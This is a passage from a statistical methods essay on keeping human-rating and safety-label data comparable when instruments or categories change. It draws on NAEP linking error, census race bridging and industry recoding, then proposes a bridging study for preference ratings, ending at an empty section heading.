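$A$ and $B$ are only estimates. If chance had put different pupils in the two groups, both numbers would have been slightly different, and so would every converted score. This uncertainty is called linking error. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the government agency that runs NAEP, adds it to the two usual sources of error. In NCES's *NAEP Variance Estimation During Transition to Digitally Based Assessment*, the variance of a digital result is

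$$V = V_{\text{sampling}} + V_{\text{measurement}} + V_{\text{linking}}$$

Sampling error arises because only some pupils take the test, and measurement error arises because a limited number of questions can't measure ability exactly. To get the variance of a change since the paper test, NCES adds the variance of the paper result to that of the new result.

Whether a trend is significant can depend on linking error. Suppose 500 pupils took the paper test in the invented case and 2,200 took the digital one. If we treat them as simple random samples, the linking error near the average is about 1.8 points. A few years later, a new group takes the digital test, and its converted average is four points below an old paper average. Each average has a standard error of 1 point. If we ignore linking error, the margin of error for the change is about ±2.8 points, so the fall looks real. If we include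 it, the margin is about ±4.5 points, so the fall could be due to chance.

The linking error depends on the two groups in the original comparison, so testing more pupils later would help only a little. The error affects every later comparison with the paper results. But most of it cancels when we compare two digital averages converted with the same formula, because both contain the same error in $B$.

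The error also grows for results far from the average. Since $x = Ay + B$, the linking variance at a score of $y$ is

$$y^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A) + 2y\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) + \mathrm{Var}(B)$$

NCES uses a quadratic formula of this kind and estimates its coefficients by simulation. For a developer, the converted score of an unusually good or bad model is therefore less certain than that of an average one.

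### From paper to tablets in 2017

In 2017 NAEP moved its mathematics and reading tests for grades 4 and 8 from paper to tablets. Staff adapted about two-thirds of the 2015 questions to the screen without changing their content. But NCES expected the same question to be harder on a tablet, so it didn't use these questions as anchors between the two versions.

NAEP explains that it linked its 2017 tablet results to 2015 in two steps. In 2017, some pupils took the complete 2015 test on paper, so the shared questions could link the 2017 paper results to 2015. NCES then matched the tablet results to the 2017 paper results using randomly equivalent groups of pupils.

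NCES (2018) explained in a letter to Louisiana's education department that it had randomly assigned pupils within schools to take the test on paper or on a tablet. In each state, about 500 pupils took the paper version and 2,200 the tablet version. In grade 4, the tablet groups' average share of correct answers was lower than the paper groups' by 5.3 percentage points in reading and 3.7 points in mathematics. In grade 8, it was lower by 1.9 points in reading and 2.9 points in mathematics. Without the paper groups, the country would have seemed to be getting worse at both subjects.

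### Louisiana's objection

NCES made the same adjustment for every pupil in a given grade and subject. John White, Louisiana's superintendent of education, worried that this was unfair to states where pupils had little experience taking tests on a screen. Louisiana's reported score for grade 4 reading fell by 4.6 points between 2015 and 2017. *The 2017 NAEP Results* (Bjorklund-Young and Steiner, 2018) reports a fall of only 1.6 points among pupils who took the paper version.

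NCES replied that none of Louisiana's differences between tablet and paper were statistically significant after the national adjustment. Tablet scores were 3.0 points lower in grade 4 reading and 2.5 lower in grade 8 mathematics, but 0.5 higher in grade 4 mathematics and 1.5 higher in grade 8 reading. If the state's pupils had been generally bad with tablets, we would expect all four differences to be negative.

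However, with 500 paper tests per state and the standard deviations in the invented case, a gap would have to reach about 3.5 points to be significant. A real three-point disadvantage in Louisiana could therefore easily have gone undetected.

NCES also made the same comparison for all 52 states and jurisdictions, in two subjects and two grades. Of these 208 comparisons, 21 were significant at the usual 5% level, about twice as many as chance alone should produce. NCES regarded this as largely consistent with sampling error, and only two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. That correction reduces false alarms about particular states, but it doesn't show that the tablets had the same effect in all of them. Most likely, the effect varied somewhat between states but NCES couldn't tell which ones needed a different adjustment.

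Bjorklund-Young and Steiner found some support for White's explanation. In grade 4, states that already used online tests did better between 2015 and 2017 than states that used paper, by about 2 points in reading and 1.6 in mathematics. The pattern was weaker in grade 8. Chalkbeat's *Did computer testing muddle this year’s NAEP results?* points out that this is only a correlation, and the two groups of states could differ in other ways. NCES had assigned pupils to the tablet and paper versions at random, so a better test would be whether the gap between the versions was larger in states without online tests. But NCES had not yet published the paper results for each state.

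### Did one adjustment work for everyone?

Later evidence mostly supports using the same adjustment for the main groups of pupils. *Digital Assessment Mode Effects in K-12* pools NAEP's randomised comparisons, which cover about 930,000 pupils and 1,385 questions in six subjects. Pupils generally did worse on digital tests, especially in the lower grades. After an adjustment for this overall effect, the remaining differences by gender, race, disability, knowledge of English and family income were small and mostly not significant. The results aren't broken down by experience with online tests, though, so they don't directly address White's point.

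Pupils' reports of how hard the test was and how much effort they made didn't consistently match the differences in scores. So a developer probably can't replace a comparison of two rating pages with a survey of which one raters find harder.

NAEP moved its grade 12 tests to tablets in 2019 and found no significant remaining difference between the old and new versions for any major group. The closest to an exception was reading among students still learning English, whose scores differed by 4.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1. That difference would be barely significant if it were the only comparison, but one such result among 26 is unsurprising.

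TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, provides more direct evidence about familiarity with computers. Before the test began moving to computers in 2019, its organisers ran an experiment in 25 countries. Each pupil answered some questions on paper and others on a computer, with half starting on paper and half on the computer.

The organisers set aside 53 of the 419 questions because they clearly worked differently on a screen. For example, pupils struggled to enter fractions or had to scroll to see everything. The rest looked much the same in both versions, but the share of correct answers was still about 3.5 percentage points lower on the computer in mathematics and 1.6 points lower in science. In mathematics, this lowered the average by 14 points on the TIMSS scale, about a quarter of a year's progress in primary school.

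Pupils ranked almost the same on the two versions, with correlations above 0.95. The drop was also similar for boys and girls, for pupils with many or few books at home, and for those with high or low confidence in using computers. Together these characteristics explained less than 2% of the variation in the drop. This counts against White's explanation, although confidence isn't the same as practice with online tests. The effect seemed to vary between countries, but the schools weren't random samples, so the study couldn't establish by how much.

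The organisers decided that the shared questions weren't a safe enough link between the paper and digital tests. They planned to have each country that moved to computers give the digital test to about 4,500 pupils and the paper questions to another 1,500. They would then apply the same conversion to every country, and each country could check whether it fitted its own pupils.

### When only the device changes

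In 2024 NAEP began to replace its Surface Pro tablets with Chromebooks, which have a slightly smaller screen and no stylus. Donoghue and Xu's *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading* compared the two devices in grade 12, with pupils in the same schools divided almost equally between them. If the scores from the two devices could not be linked, NAEP could have continued the trend using only the scores of pupils who used the Surface Pro.

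The average share of correct answers differed between the two devices by 0.1 percentage points in mathematics and 0.2 in reading, both well within the margin of error. NAEP therefore treated the questions as anchors across the two devices and reported a combined result.

No group showed a significant difference either, but the estimates for small groups are imprecise. American Indian and Alaska Native pupils scored 5.6 points higher in mathematics on the Surface Pro than on the Chromebook, with a standard error of 5.8. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points in favour of the Chromebook to 17 in favour of the Surface Pro.

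Changing the device sometimes makes old and new results hard to compare. In 2017, grade 8 pupils who took NAEP's writing test on tablets did worse than pupils who used laptops that year or in 2011. NCES's *2017 Writing* explains that the agency ran a comparison study but couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the device and how much from pupils' writing skills.

For 2026, NAEP planned to let pupils use their schools' own devices where these were good enough. Schools with suitable equipment may differ from the rest in other ways, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of the device. According to NCES's *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) 2026* (2025), NAEP planned to have some of the well-equipped schools use its devices anyway. A developer faces the same problem if raters choose when to switch to a new rating page, because those who switch early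 may judge differently from the others whichever page they use.

### Anchor responses for feedback data

A developer can keep a fixed set of anchor responses and their prompts, and have people rate them under every version of the rating page. This has one advantage over what NAEP can do, because people rate the same responses with both instruments, while NAEP has to compare two groups of students who are equal only on average.

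The linear formula suits ratings such as a harm score from 0 to 100. It doesn't suit "safe" or "unsafe" labels, because their mean determines their standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the labels are "unsafe", the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Preference labels need another approach, which a later section covers.

To link ratings from an old page to a new one, a developer should have the anchors rated again on the old page while other raters judge them on the new one. The old ratings of the anchors aren't enough. If one group of raters judged them in 2024 and another judges them on a new page in 2026, a difference in the ratings could come from the raters rather than the page. NAEP avoided this problem in 1988 by giving both versions of its reading test in the same year.

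The anchors should cover the main kinds of response the developer cares about, such as different languages, topics and lengths, with enough of each kind to check whether the link between the old and new scales holds for it.

The 1986 anomaly is also a reason to be careful about where the anchors appear. An answer that seemed thorough among other answers from 2024 may seem thin right after several from a newer model. Raters may also judge the anchors differently if they see them as a separate batch. It is safer to scatter the anchors among ordinary items and to keep the surrounding items similar on the old and new pages. The developer should also record what the rater could see, because hiding the end of an answer until the rater scrolls down changes the item in practice.

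Anchors can also go out of date even when their text stays the same. Kolen cites Zwick's example of a NAEP science question about acid rain that became easier over the years, presumably because the news covered the subject so much. Similarly, a stored answer about medical treatment may become wrong as the evidence changes, and raters may grow tired of a style that once impressed them.

A developer will therefore have to replace some anchors from time to time. Zwick and colleagues recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two tests in a row. A developer could similarly run new anchor responses alongside the old ones for two rounds before relying on them. Even then, errors build up over successive links. If a developer changes the page five times and each link has an independent error of 1.8 points, a comparison between the first page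 and the last has a linking error of about 4 points.

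## Can old labels be translated when the categories change?

NAEP could convert scores with a formula because both of its tests placed pupils on a numerical scale, but categories such as "hate" and "privacy" don't have one. If a developer's old labels have one category for "violence and hate" and its new labels separate the two, it needs a crosswalk, which is a table or model that converts one set of categories into the other. The best-known example comes from the US census, which has changed how it asks about race several times.

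### When people could mark several races

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the standard that US federal agencies follow for data on race. The 1977 version had four race categories and expected people to choose one. A 1997 revision let them choose several, and the 2000 census told people to mark one or more. About 6.8 million people, or 2.4% of the population, marked at least two.

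The revision also separated Asians from Pacific Islanders, making five categories. These give 31 possible answers, from a single race to all five. Six convert to the old categories without guesswork: the five single races and the combination of Asian and Pacific Islander, which the old standard treated as one group. For the other 25, we would have to know which race the person would have chosen if the form had allowed only one.

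How much this matters depends on the group. In the 2000 US census, 211.5 million people marked only white and another 5.5 million marked white with something else. The white total could change by less than 3%, no matter how the second group would have answered the old question. But 2.5 million people marked only American Indian or Alaska Native, and 1.6 million marked it with another race, so that group's total under the old question could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.1 million.

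This created a problem for the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which publishes death rates by race. It divides the number of deaths from death certificates by the population from the census. NCHS's *U.S. Census Populations With Bridged Race Categories* explains that many data systems, including birth and death records, still used the 1977 categories after the census had changed.

Suppose a city's death certificates, which allow one race each, record 800 deaths of Black residents. On the census, 95,000 residents mark only Black and 8,000 mark both Black and white. Dividing by 95,000 gives a death rate of 842 per 100,000, and dividing by 103,000 gives 777. If 5,000 of the 8,000 would have chosen Black on a form with one answer, the comparable population is 100,000 and the rate is 800.

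### Estimating the answer people would have given

To make this estimate, NCHS needed people who had answered both kinds of question, and it found them in its National Health Interview Survey. Since 1982, that survey had let people choose several races and had then asked those who did to name a primary one, according to ODPHP's *Bridged-Race Population Estimates*.

NCHS pooled the survey's data from 1997 to 2000 and fitted regression models to the answers. NCHS's *Documentation for Bridged-Race April 1, 2000 Population Estimates* describes how the models used facts about each person and their county to predict the probability of each possible primary race. The Census Bureau then applied these probabilities to the 2000 census. In simplified notation, the estimated population of race $k$ is

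$$\hat N_k = N_k + \sum_i p_{ik}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of people who marked only race $k$, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability that person $i$, who marked several races, would name $k$ as the primary one. In the invented city, the average probability of naming Black would be 0.625, so the 8,000 people would add 5,000 to the Black population.

OMB had suggested simpler rules, such as counting each person who reported both Black and white as half of each. The regressions can do better because people with the same two races don't all choose the same one when asked for a single race. For instance, the race people chose was related to the share of multiracial people in their county, and this relationship differed between combinations of races. A single national percentage would have been wrong for many counties, even if it gave the right national total.

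NCHS converted the new answers into the old categories, and *The Morris Hansen Lecture 2004 Bridging the Gap* (2008) says that NCHS planned to do so only while anyone needed the estimates. Converting the old answers into the new categories would have been harder. Someone who marked "white" in 1990 might have marked white and Asian in 2000, but nothing on the 1990 form identifies that person. The agency would have had to estimate probabilities for everybody, instead of only for the 2.4% who marked several races.

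The method assumes that a person's primary race in the survey is the race they would have chosen on a form with one answer, but having just listed two races might affect which one they name. A relative or funeral director usually supplies the race on a death certificate, and may not choose the one the person would have named. The Census Bureau also used the bridging method again for the 2010 census, a decade after the survey answers behind it were collected, when people might have thought about their identity differently.

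A developer can ask raters to choose every harm category that applies and then the main one. If it later moves to a form that allows only one category, these paired answers will be evidence of how the old labels convert. It should still test the single-choice form on some items, because raters may answer it differently.

### The multiracial count of 2020

The number of Americans counted as multiracial rose from 9.0 million (2.9% of the population) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020. Both censuses let people mark several races, so the list of categories did not cause the increase this time.

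The 2020 census form also began asking people who ticked white or Black to write in their origins, such as German or Jamaican. The Census Bureau read up to 200 characters of each written answer, compared with 30 in 2010, and assigned more codes to it. Someone who ticked only "white" and wrote "Mexican" could therefore count as both white and "some other race".

The totals suggest that this had a large effect. The number of people counted as white and "some other race" rose from 1.7 million to 19.3 million, which accounts for about 71% of the multiracial increase. Some of these people did tick both boxes, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the coding alone. But Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, conclude that the boom was largely a statistical illusion, because the new procedure confused people's ancestry with their racial identity. The Census Bureau believes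 the changes give a fuller picture of how people identify, but it also advises caution in comparing the two censuses.

The dispute is partly about what "multiracial" means. The new coding may identify people whom the old form missed if the term means having origins in several groups, but if it means seeing oneself as multiracial, a person who ticked one box has already indicated that they do not.

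Anyone with the original answers can apply the 2010 rules to them to measure the effect of the coding, but not the effect of the new form. A developer that turns raters' comments into harm categories should likewise keep the comments, the boxes raters ticked, and the final category.

### The 2024 standard

The race standard changed again in March 2024. Data Foundation's *FACT SHEET* describes the main revisions. Previously, forms asked whether people were Hispanic and then asked their race. The new standard combines the two questions and lets people tick as many boxes as apply. It also adds a Middle Eastern or North African category, for people the old standard generally counted as white.

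Merging the questions makes conversion difficult in both directions. Someone who ticks only "Hispanic or Latino" on the new form might have answered the old race question with white, Black or "some other race", or left it blank. Someone who answered "Hispanic" and "white" on the old form might tick both boxes on the new one or only the first. A bridge would need people who had answered both versions, as NCHS's did.

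The new Middle Eastern or North African category is easier to convert back, because the old standard counted anyone who would tick only that box as white. The result matches the old definition but may not match the old answers, since some of these people had been choosing "some other race". Converting old answers into the new category requires more detail than "white". The 2020 census had that detail for many people because they wrote in their origins, and the Census Bureau used it to count 3.5 million people of Middle Eastern or North African descent.

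It is unclear how widely agencies will use the new standard. It took effect immediately for new data collections, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) gave agencies until March 2029 to update existing ones. The Trump administration has since moved that deadline to September 2029. It has also postponed agencies' action plans twice, most recently to March 2027 (Office of Management and Budget, 2026). In December 2025, an administration official publicly confirmed for the first time that the changes were under review (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025).

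In May 2026 the Census Bureau said that its largest survey, the American Community Survey, would use the 1997 standard in 2027, reversing its earlier plan (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*, 2026). Some other agencies have already switched to the newer one, so federal datasets from the same year can now have different categories.

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed dropping the race question from the 2030 census. The question has been part of every census since 1790, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the bureau argues that the count should be "colorblind". Civil rights advocates warn that the change would jeopardize the data used to enforce anti-discrimination laws. People had submitted 149,928 comments when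 the public comment period closed on November 2, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). The bureau must send its list of topics to Congress by April 1, 2027.

Bridging can't replace a question that has been removed. NCHS could estimate a primary race because people had said which races applied to them. Without those answers, statisticians would have to predict race from other data or link people to records that contain it.

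### Giving each business two codes

Industry statistics are easier to convert, because a statistical office can reclassify a business without asking anyone's opinion. The earlier example of businesses with two codes comes from 2008, when the European Union revised its industry classification, NACE. Some activities moved to very different sections. Publishing, for example, moved from manufacturing to "information and communication", which also includes telecommunications and software.

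An office with only the old totals could not work out the new ones, because it would not know how much of total manufacturing output came from publishers.

Van den Brakel and colleagues say that the businesses in the sample must at least have both the old and new codes, but that it is better to recode every business on the register from which the statistical office draws its samples. The office then knows how many businesses belong to each new category and can weight its survey results accordingly. If the sample contains too few businesses in a new category, the office may also have to sample more of them.

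As with industry data, a developer that has kept an old prompt and answer can have someone classify them again, whereas NCHS could not go back to everyone who answered the 1990 census. But the new label still depends on judgment, so another rater might choose differently.

### How safety categories have changed

Published safety taxonomies have changed quickly, and the revisions include splits, mergers and entirely new categories.

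| Earlier version | Later version | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023), 6 categories | Llama Guard 2 (2024), 11 categories | "Violence and hate" gave way to separate categories for violent crimes and hate |
| Llama Guard 2, 11 categories | Llama Guard 3 (2024), 14 categories | Meta added defamation, elections and misuse of code tools |
| MLCommons v0.5 (2024), 13 categories | AILuminate v1.0 (2024), 12 categories | Elections became part of "specialized advice" |
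| BeaverTails (2023), 14 categories | PKU-SafeRLHF (2024), 19 categories | The developers added three levels of severity |

Llama Guard is Meta's family of safety classifiers, and MLCommons is an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, including AILuminate. The last row compares two related datasets from researchers at Peking University.

Matching categories by name translates old labels only roughly. The first Llama Guard had a category for guns and illegal weapons, which also covered explosives. In the second version, instructions for making an unregistered gun belong under non-violent crimes, while those for a powerful bomb belong under indiscriminate weapons. The old category is therefore split between two new ones, and the non-violent crimes category also includes fraud, drug crimes and hacking.

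No rule can translate old category labels into PKU-SafeRLHF's severity levels, because an item labeled only "violence" could be mild or extreme.

A crosswalk with reliable numbers requires items that people have labelled under both versions. The AIMS prompts from the first section each have an old and a new label, but those labels only separate safe prompts from harmful ones, so they can't show how a category such as weapons divides.

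### Splitting a category

A small double-coded sample can be used to estimate how old labels divide among new categories. Suppose a developer has 1,000 items labelled "violence and hate" and wants to separate the two. Raters reclassify 200 of the items, chosen at random, and put 140 under violence and 60 under hate. The developer can then estimate that the full set contains 700 violent items and 300 hateful ones.

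The usual 95% margin of error for these totals is

$$1.96 \times 1000 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 64$$

The number of violent items is therefore probably between about 636 and 764. (The exact margin is slightly smaller, about 57, because the developer already knows the new labels of 200 of the items.) The estimate assumes that the 200 were a random sample and that the raters classified them correctly. If the developer had relabelled only recent items, or only those that looked easy, the margin would be a poor measure of the real error.

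The estimate doesn't reveal the label of any of the other 800 items. The developer could treat them in several ways:

| Treatment of the other 800 | Total violence | Total hate | Labels likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label them all as violence | 940 | 60 | 560 of 800 |
| Assign labels at random, 70% violence | About 700 | About 300 | 464 of 800 |
| Count each as 0.7 violence and 0.3 hate | 700 | 300 | No single label |

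Labelling everything as violence gets the most individual labels right but makes the totals badly wrong. Random assignment gets the totals about right, but only 58% of its labels are correct (0.7² + 0.3²). The fractions are best for a chart of totals. A classifier trained on them would learn how common each category is but not how to tell violence from hate, since every item would have the same fractions.

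The developer can improve the labels by using what it knows about each item, as NCHS did with people and counties. Suppose 80 of the 200 double-coded items mention a social group, and raters put 52 of those under hate, but only 8 of the other 120. An item then has a 65% chance of belonging under hate if it mentions a group and about a 7% chance if it doesn't. Choosing the likelier label for each item would be right about 82% of the time, up from 70%.

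That rule would still give a poor total. If 40% of the remaining items mention a group, the rule would label 320 items as hate, when only about 240 are. Adding up the probabilities would give a better estimate.

The probabilities also work better for a different batch. If 70% of the items in another batch mentioned a group, the estimated share of hate would be 47.5%, so a flat 30% would be far too low. But this works only if raters used "violence and hate" in the same way for both batches, and if mentioning a group is as strong a sign of hate in the second batch as in the first.

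### Merging categories and moving their boundaries

If two old categories become one, the developer can relabel every item without new ratings, as long as it counts items that had both labels only once. For example, if 300 items have the label "elections", 500 have "specialized advice" and 40 have both, the merged category has 760 items, not 800.

However, the merged labels may not match what raters would have chosen from the shorter list. Seeing "elections" on the longer list may remind raters to flag a false claim about voting that they would otherwise have let pass. The rearranged tweet questions in the second section show that layout alone can change how many items raters flag, so the totals could jump even if the old labels are merged perfectly. A small parallel run would show whether they do.

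When a category's boundary moves, more of the old labels need checking, because responses that were outside the category may now belong in it. Suppose raters marked 9,000 of a developer's 10,000 responses as safe under a taxonomy with no elections category, and the developer then adds one. If it double-codes only the 1,000 unsafe responses, it will miss every false claim about voting that raters had marked as safe.

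Finding these responses takes a lot of relabeling because they are rare. If the developer relabeled a random 500 of the 9,000 safe responses and found five that belong under elections, it would estimate 90 in total, but the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 210. Searching for words such as "ballot" and "polling station" would find likely cases with less relabeling. The developer would still need to relabel a sample of the responses without those words to estimate how many the search had missed.

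## How would a bridging study for preference data work?

Searches of preprints found no study that ran an old and a new rating page in parallel for a preference or safety dataset. The design below therefore combines established methods from surveys and testing, and nobody has shown that it works for feedback data.

The closest published experiment is *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), which randomly assigned people to read chatbot responses or hear a synthetic voice speak them. The responses came from 100 prompts in PRISM, and about nine people in each group scored each response from 1 to 100.

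Listeners scored responses about seven points higher on average than readers did. A shift like this should cancel when people compare two responses, and the average gap between the responses showed no significant change. But for individual prompts, the gap typically changed by about 13 points in either direction, which is very unlikely to be due to chance alone (p < 0.001). Readers and listeners gave the higher average score to the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts.

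The 53% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two groups of nine readers would prefer the same response. A bridging study therefore has to measure how much readers disagree when they use the same page, as well as when they use different pages.

### Setting up the study

The developer first freezes both instruments. Freezing the old one means restoring everything that could have affected a label, including the instructions, the answer options, the rater training, and how the page displayed tables and long answers. The new page should already have been piloted.

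The developer should also decide in advance how large a shift would matter and which kinds of response it will examine separately. As van den Brakel and colleagues point out, testing many possibilities afterwards makes false alarms more likely.

The pairs should come from both the archive and current data. Archived pairs show how the page affects the kind of data the developer hopes to reuse, and current pairs show whether the effect is the same for newer models. Within each source, the developer can sample at random from each language, topic and length, much as it would for anchor items.

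A bridging study that left out close pairs would probably miss much of the effect of changing the instrument. Broukhim and colleagues found that readers and listeners agreed more often on the winner when the gap between the two responses was larger. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better", because raters are so inconsistent about close pairs.

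The developer then assigns its ordinary raters to the pages at random, to avoid the problem that the American parallel survey seems to have had before 1994. Each rater could use both pages, but someone who has learned from reasoning traces to look for arithmetic mistakes may keep looking for them on a page without traces, so separate groups are safer for that kind of change. Van den Brakel and colleagues also suggest considering a double-blind design, since people may behave differently if they know they are in an experiment.

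Each pair goes to four different people, two on each page. The page should show the two responses in random order, because position can affect the vote. In the listening experiment, both groups favoured the response that came second.

Votes from the old page can still count as normal production data, so a longer study enlarges the comparison group at little extra cost. When Statistics Netherlands redesigned its travel survey in 1998, it assigned 13,000 addresses a month to the old version and 2,000 to the new one for six months, then gradually shifted addresses to the new version. A longer study would also show whether the effect changes as raters gain experience, as it did with the AI assistant at Google DeepMind.

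### Why archived labels are not enough

Comparing the new votes with archived labels would be cheaper but, as with anchor items, it would mix the effect of the page with changes in the raters and their norms. Even one person's standards can change. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator who rated some images again after six months agreed only moderately with their earlier ratings (weighted kappa of 0.54), and the researchers suspect that the annotator had become more critical.

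Archived ratings sometimes hold up well. The average score from people who read the PRISM responses differed from the original raters' average by only 0.4 points. But the researchers could know this only by collecting new ratings of the text, and similar averages don't show that both groups would prefer the same responses.

An archive with one vote per pair also can't show how often the original raters would have disagreed with each other. If the archive has at least two votes per pair, the developer can compare them with new votes collected on the old page, using the method described next. Because the page is the same, the comparison measures how far raters and norms have changed. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) similarly proposes repeating labelling tasks at different times and in different settings to learn what affects their reliability.

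### Measuring how far votes shift

For a given pair of answers, let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen rater votes for A on the old page, and $q$ the chance on the new page. Two raters disagree when one votes for A and the other for B:

| Pages the two raters use | Chance that they disagree |
|---|---|
| Both old | $2p(1-p)$ |
| Both new | $2q(1-q)$ |
| One old, one new | $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$ |

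Now subtract the average disagreement within the pages from the disagreement across them:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = p^2 - 2pq + q^2 = (p-q)^2$$

If the rating page doesn't affect how raters judge a pair of responses, two raters on different pages will disagree as often as two raters on the same page. If the new page lowers the chance that a rater prefers response A from 70% to 50%, two raters will disagree 42% of the time when both use the old page, 50% when both use the new page, and 50% when each uses a different page. The two same-page rates average 46%, so the excess disagreement across pages is 4 percentage points, or 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 change in the chance of preferring A.

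Random votes from people with no opinion, which Ghafouri and colleagues warn about, make the estimate noisier but don't add to the expected excess.

In a hypothetical study of many pairs, raters disagree 27% of the time on the old page, 23% on the new page and 33% across the two pages. The within-page rates average 25%, so the cross-page rate is 8 points higher. The square root of 0.08 is about 0.28, so the typical shift in A's chance of winning a vote is about 28 percentage points.

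This figure is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large shifts. The excess would be 8 points whether every pair shifted by 28 points or one pair in ten shifted by 89 points and the rest didn't move. The figure also omits changes that cancel within a pair. If as many raters switch to A as switch to B on the new page, $p$ and $q$ are equal, however many raters switch.

The calculation also works for "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and for forms with more than two options, where the excess is half the sum of the squared changes in each option's share. If only the new page allows ties, the developer must decide beforehand how to count them, because otherwise every tie will count as a disagreement with every vote from the old page.

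A bridging study needs to measure more than how well raters agree on each page, because two methods can each produce high agreement and still favour different images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five people judged images by comparing two at a time and by rating them singly. On the same 612 pairs, agreement was higher for direct comparisons (kappa 0.373) than for winners derived from the single ratings (0.306). This suggests that direct comparison was less noisy, but it doesn't show whether the two methods favoured the same images.

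*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) makes a similar comparison using kappas. It divides the kappa across two rounds of labelling by the geometric mean of the kappas within each round. If the order of the answers is random, raters in the invented study would disagree 50% of the time by chance, so the kappas are 0.46 and 0.54 within the pages and 0.34 across them. The ratio is 0.68, which approximates the correlation between $p$ and $q$.

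A change can show up in the excess but not in the correlation. Suppose the new page turns every 60% chance into 80% and every 40% chance into 20%. The correlation is perfect, but the excess is 4 points. The same answers still win, but a reward model would learn larger gaps between the answers.

### How many pairs the study needs

If each of the three disagreement rates comes from a separate set of 2,000 pairs, the variance of the excess in the invented study is

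$$\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{2000} + \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{2000} + \frac{0.23 \times 0.77}{2000}\right) \approx 0.000157$$

The standard error is the square root of this, or about 1.25 percentage points. So the true excess is probably between 5.5 and 10.5 points, which corresponds to a typical shift of 23 to 32 points.

That design takes 12,000 votes. Collecting all four votes on the same 2,000 pairs takes only 8,000 and can be more precise. It also turns the calculation into a simple count:

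| Two votes on the old page | Two votes on the new page | Pairs | Value per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree on the same winner | 940 | 0 |
| Agree | Agree on the other winner | 260 | +1 |
| Split | Agree | 340 | 0 |
| Agree | Split | 260 | 0 |
| Split | Split | 200 | −½ |

Here 260 pairs have a unanimous winner on the old page and the opposite unanimous winner on the new one. Even if the pages were identical, we would expect 100 reversals by chance, which is half the number of pairs that split on both pages. The other 160 are 8% of the 2,000 pairs, the same excess as before. With these counts, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points.

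Both standard errors assume that votes are independent unless they are about the same pair. But each rater judges many pairs, so a few unusual raters could affect the result. The developer should therefore repeatedly resample whole raters as well as pairs, and check how much the estimate changes.

Small shifts are hard to detect because the method squares them. A typical shift of 10 percentage points produces an excess of only 1 percentage point. For an 80% chance of detecting that, the developer would need roughly 8,000 pairs with four votes each, if about 12% of pairs split on both pages. Testing whether the new page favours a particular kind of answer is much easier, because it involves measuring an average change in one direction.

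### Finding what causes the shift

A model called Bridge, which Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offers a way to look for the features responsible. Its purpose is to explain why language models rate answers differently from people. It assumes that each answer or pair has a hidden human score, $Z^h$, and that the model's score is

$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma \cdot X$$

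$X$ is a list of features, such as length or the amount of bold text. $\gamma$ measures how much more or less the model favours each feature than people do, and $\beta$ scales the human score. For comparisons, $Z^h$ is the difference between the two answers' human scores, and $X$ is the difference in their features.

The researchers don't observe $Z^h$, so they start from the model's score. They either take the model's probability for each rating directly or estimate it from 50 repeated ratings, then convert these probabilities into $Z^l$. They then find the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best predict the human labels from $Z^l$ and $X$.

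The study tested six models on data that included 5,000 Chatbot Arena queries. Compared with people, all six gave less credit for length and for creative or engaging writing, and more for bold text. The size of these differences varied a lot between models. For example, the effect of length was −0.54 for GPT-4.1 and −2.05 for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano.

When both instruments use human raters, a developer can't obtain the rating probabilities in the same way. Two votes per page show only that A won twice, once or never, which is too little to calculate a score for each pair. Instead, the developer can fit one model to all the votes together:

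$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{A wins})}{\Pr(\text{B wins})} = \beta_k Z_i + \gamma_k \cdot X_i$$

Here $Z_i$ is A's lead in pair $i$ on the old page, and $k$ is the page. The developer sets $\beta$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0 for the old page, so the estimates for the new page show how it differs from the old one. The model treats the leads as random draws whose average can depend on the features, so it can be fitted to thousands of pairs with few votes each. For safety labels, it would also need a severity term for each rater, as in the Rasch model that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used.

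Bridge treats human judgment as the standard, but here the old page only sets the scale, so $\gamma$ doesn't reveal which page is better.

Suppose that in 600 of the 2,000 pairs, only one answer contains a table. That answer wins 48% of votes on the old page and 60% on the new one. The standard error of this 12-point rise is about 1.8 points, so the rise is probably not due to chance. But if it is about the same in all 600 pairs, it contributes 0.3 × 0.12² = 0.004 to the excess, or 0.4 of the 8 points. The developer would have found a real effect of the page, but most of the 8 points would come from something else.

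The model should therefore include a random shift for each pair, to allow for whatever the listed features don't explain. Without it, the estimates of $\gamma$ would look more certain than they are. Maia Polo and colleagues likewise name a wrong or incomplete model as the main risk of their method.

They also warn that their estimates are associations, since they didn't control which features an answer had. Random assignment partly solves this problem in a bridging study. It shows that the new page helped answers with tables, but not that the tables were the reason, because those answers may also be longer or better organised. To test whether the tables were the reason, the developer could show some raters the same answer with the table rewritten as plain text.

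### Correcting the archive with a small relabelled sample

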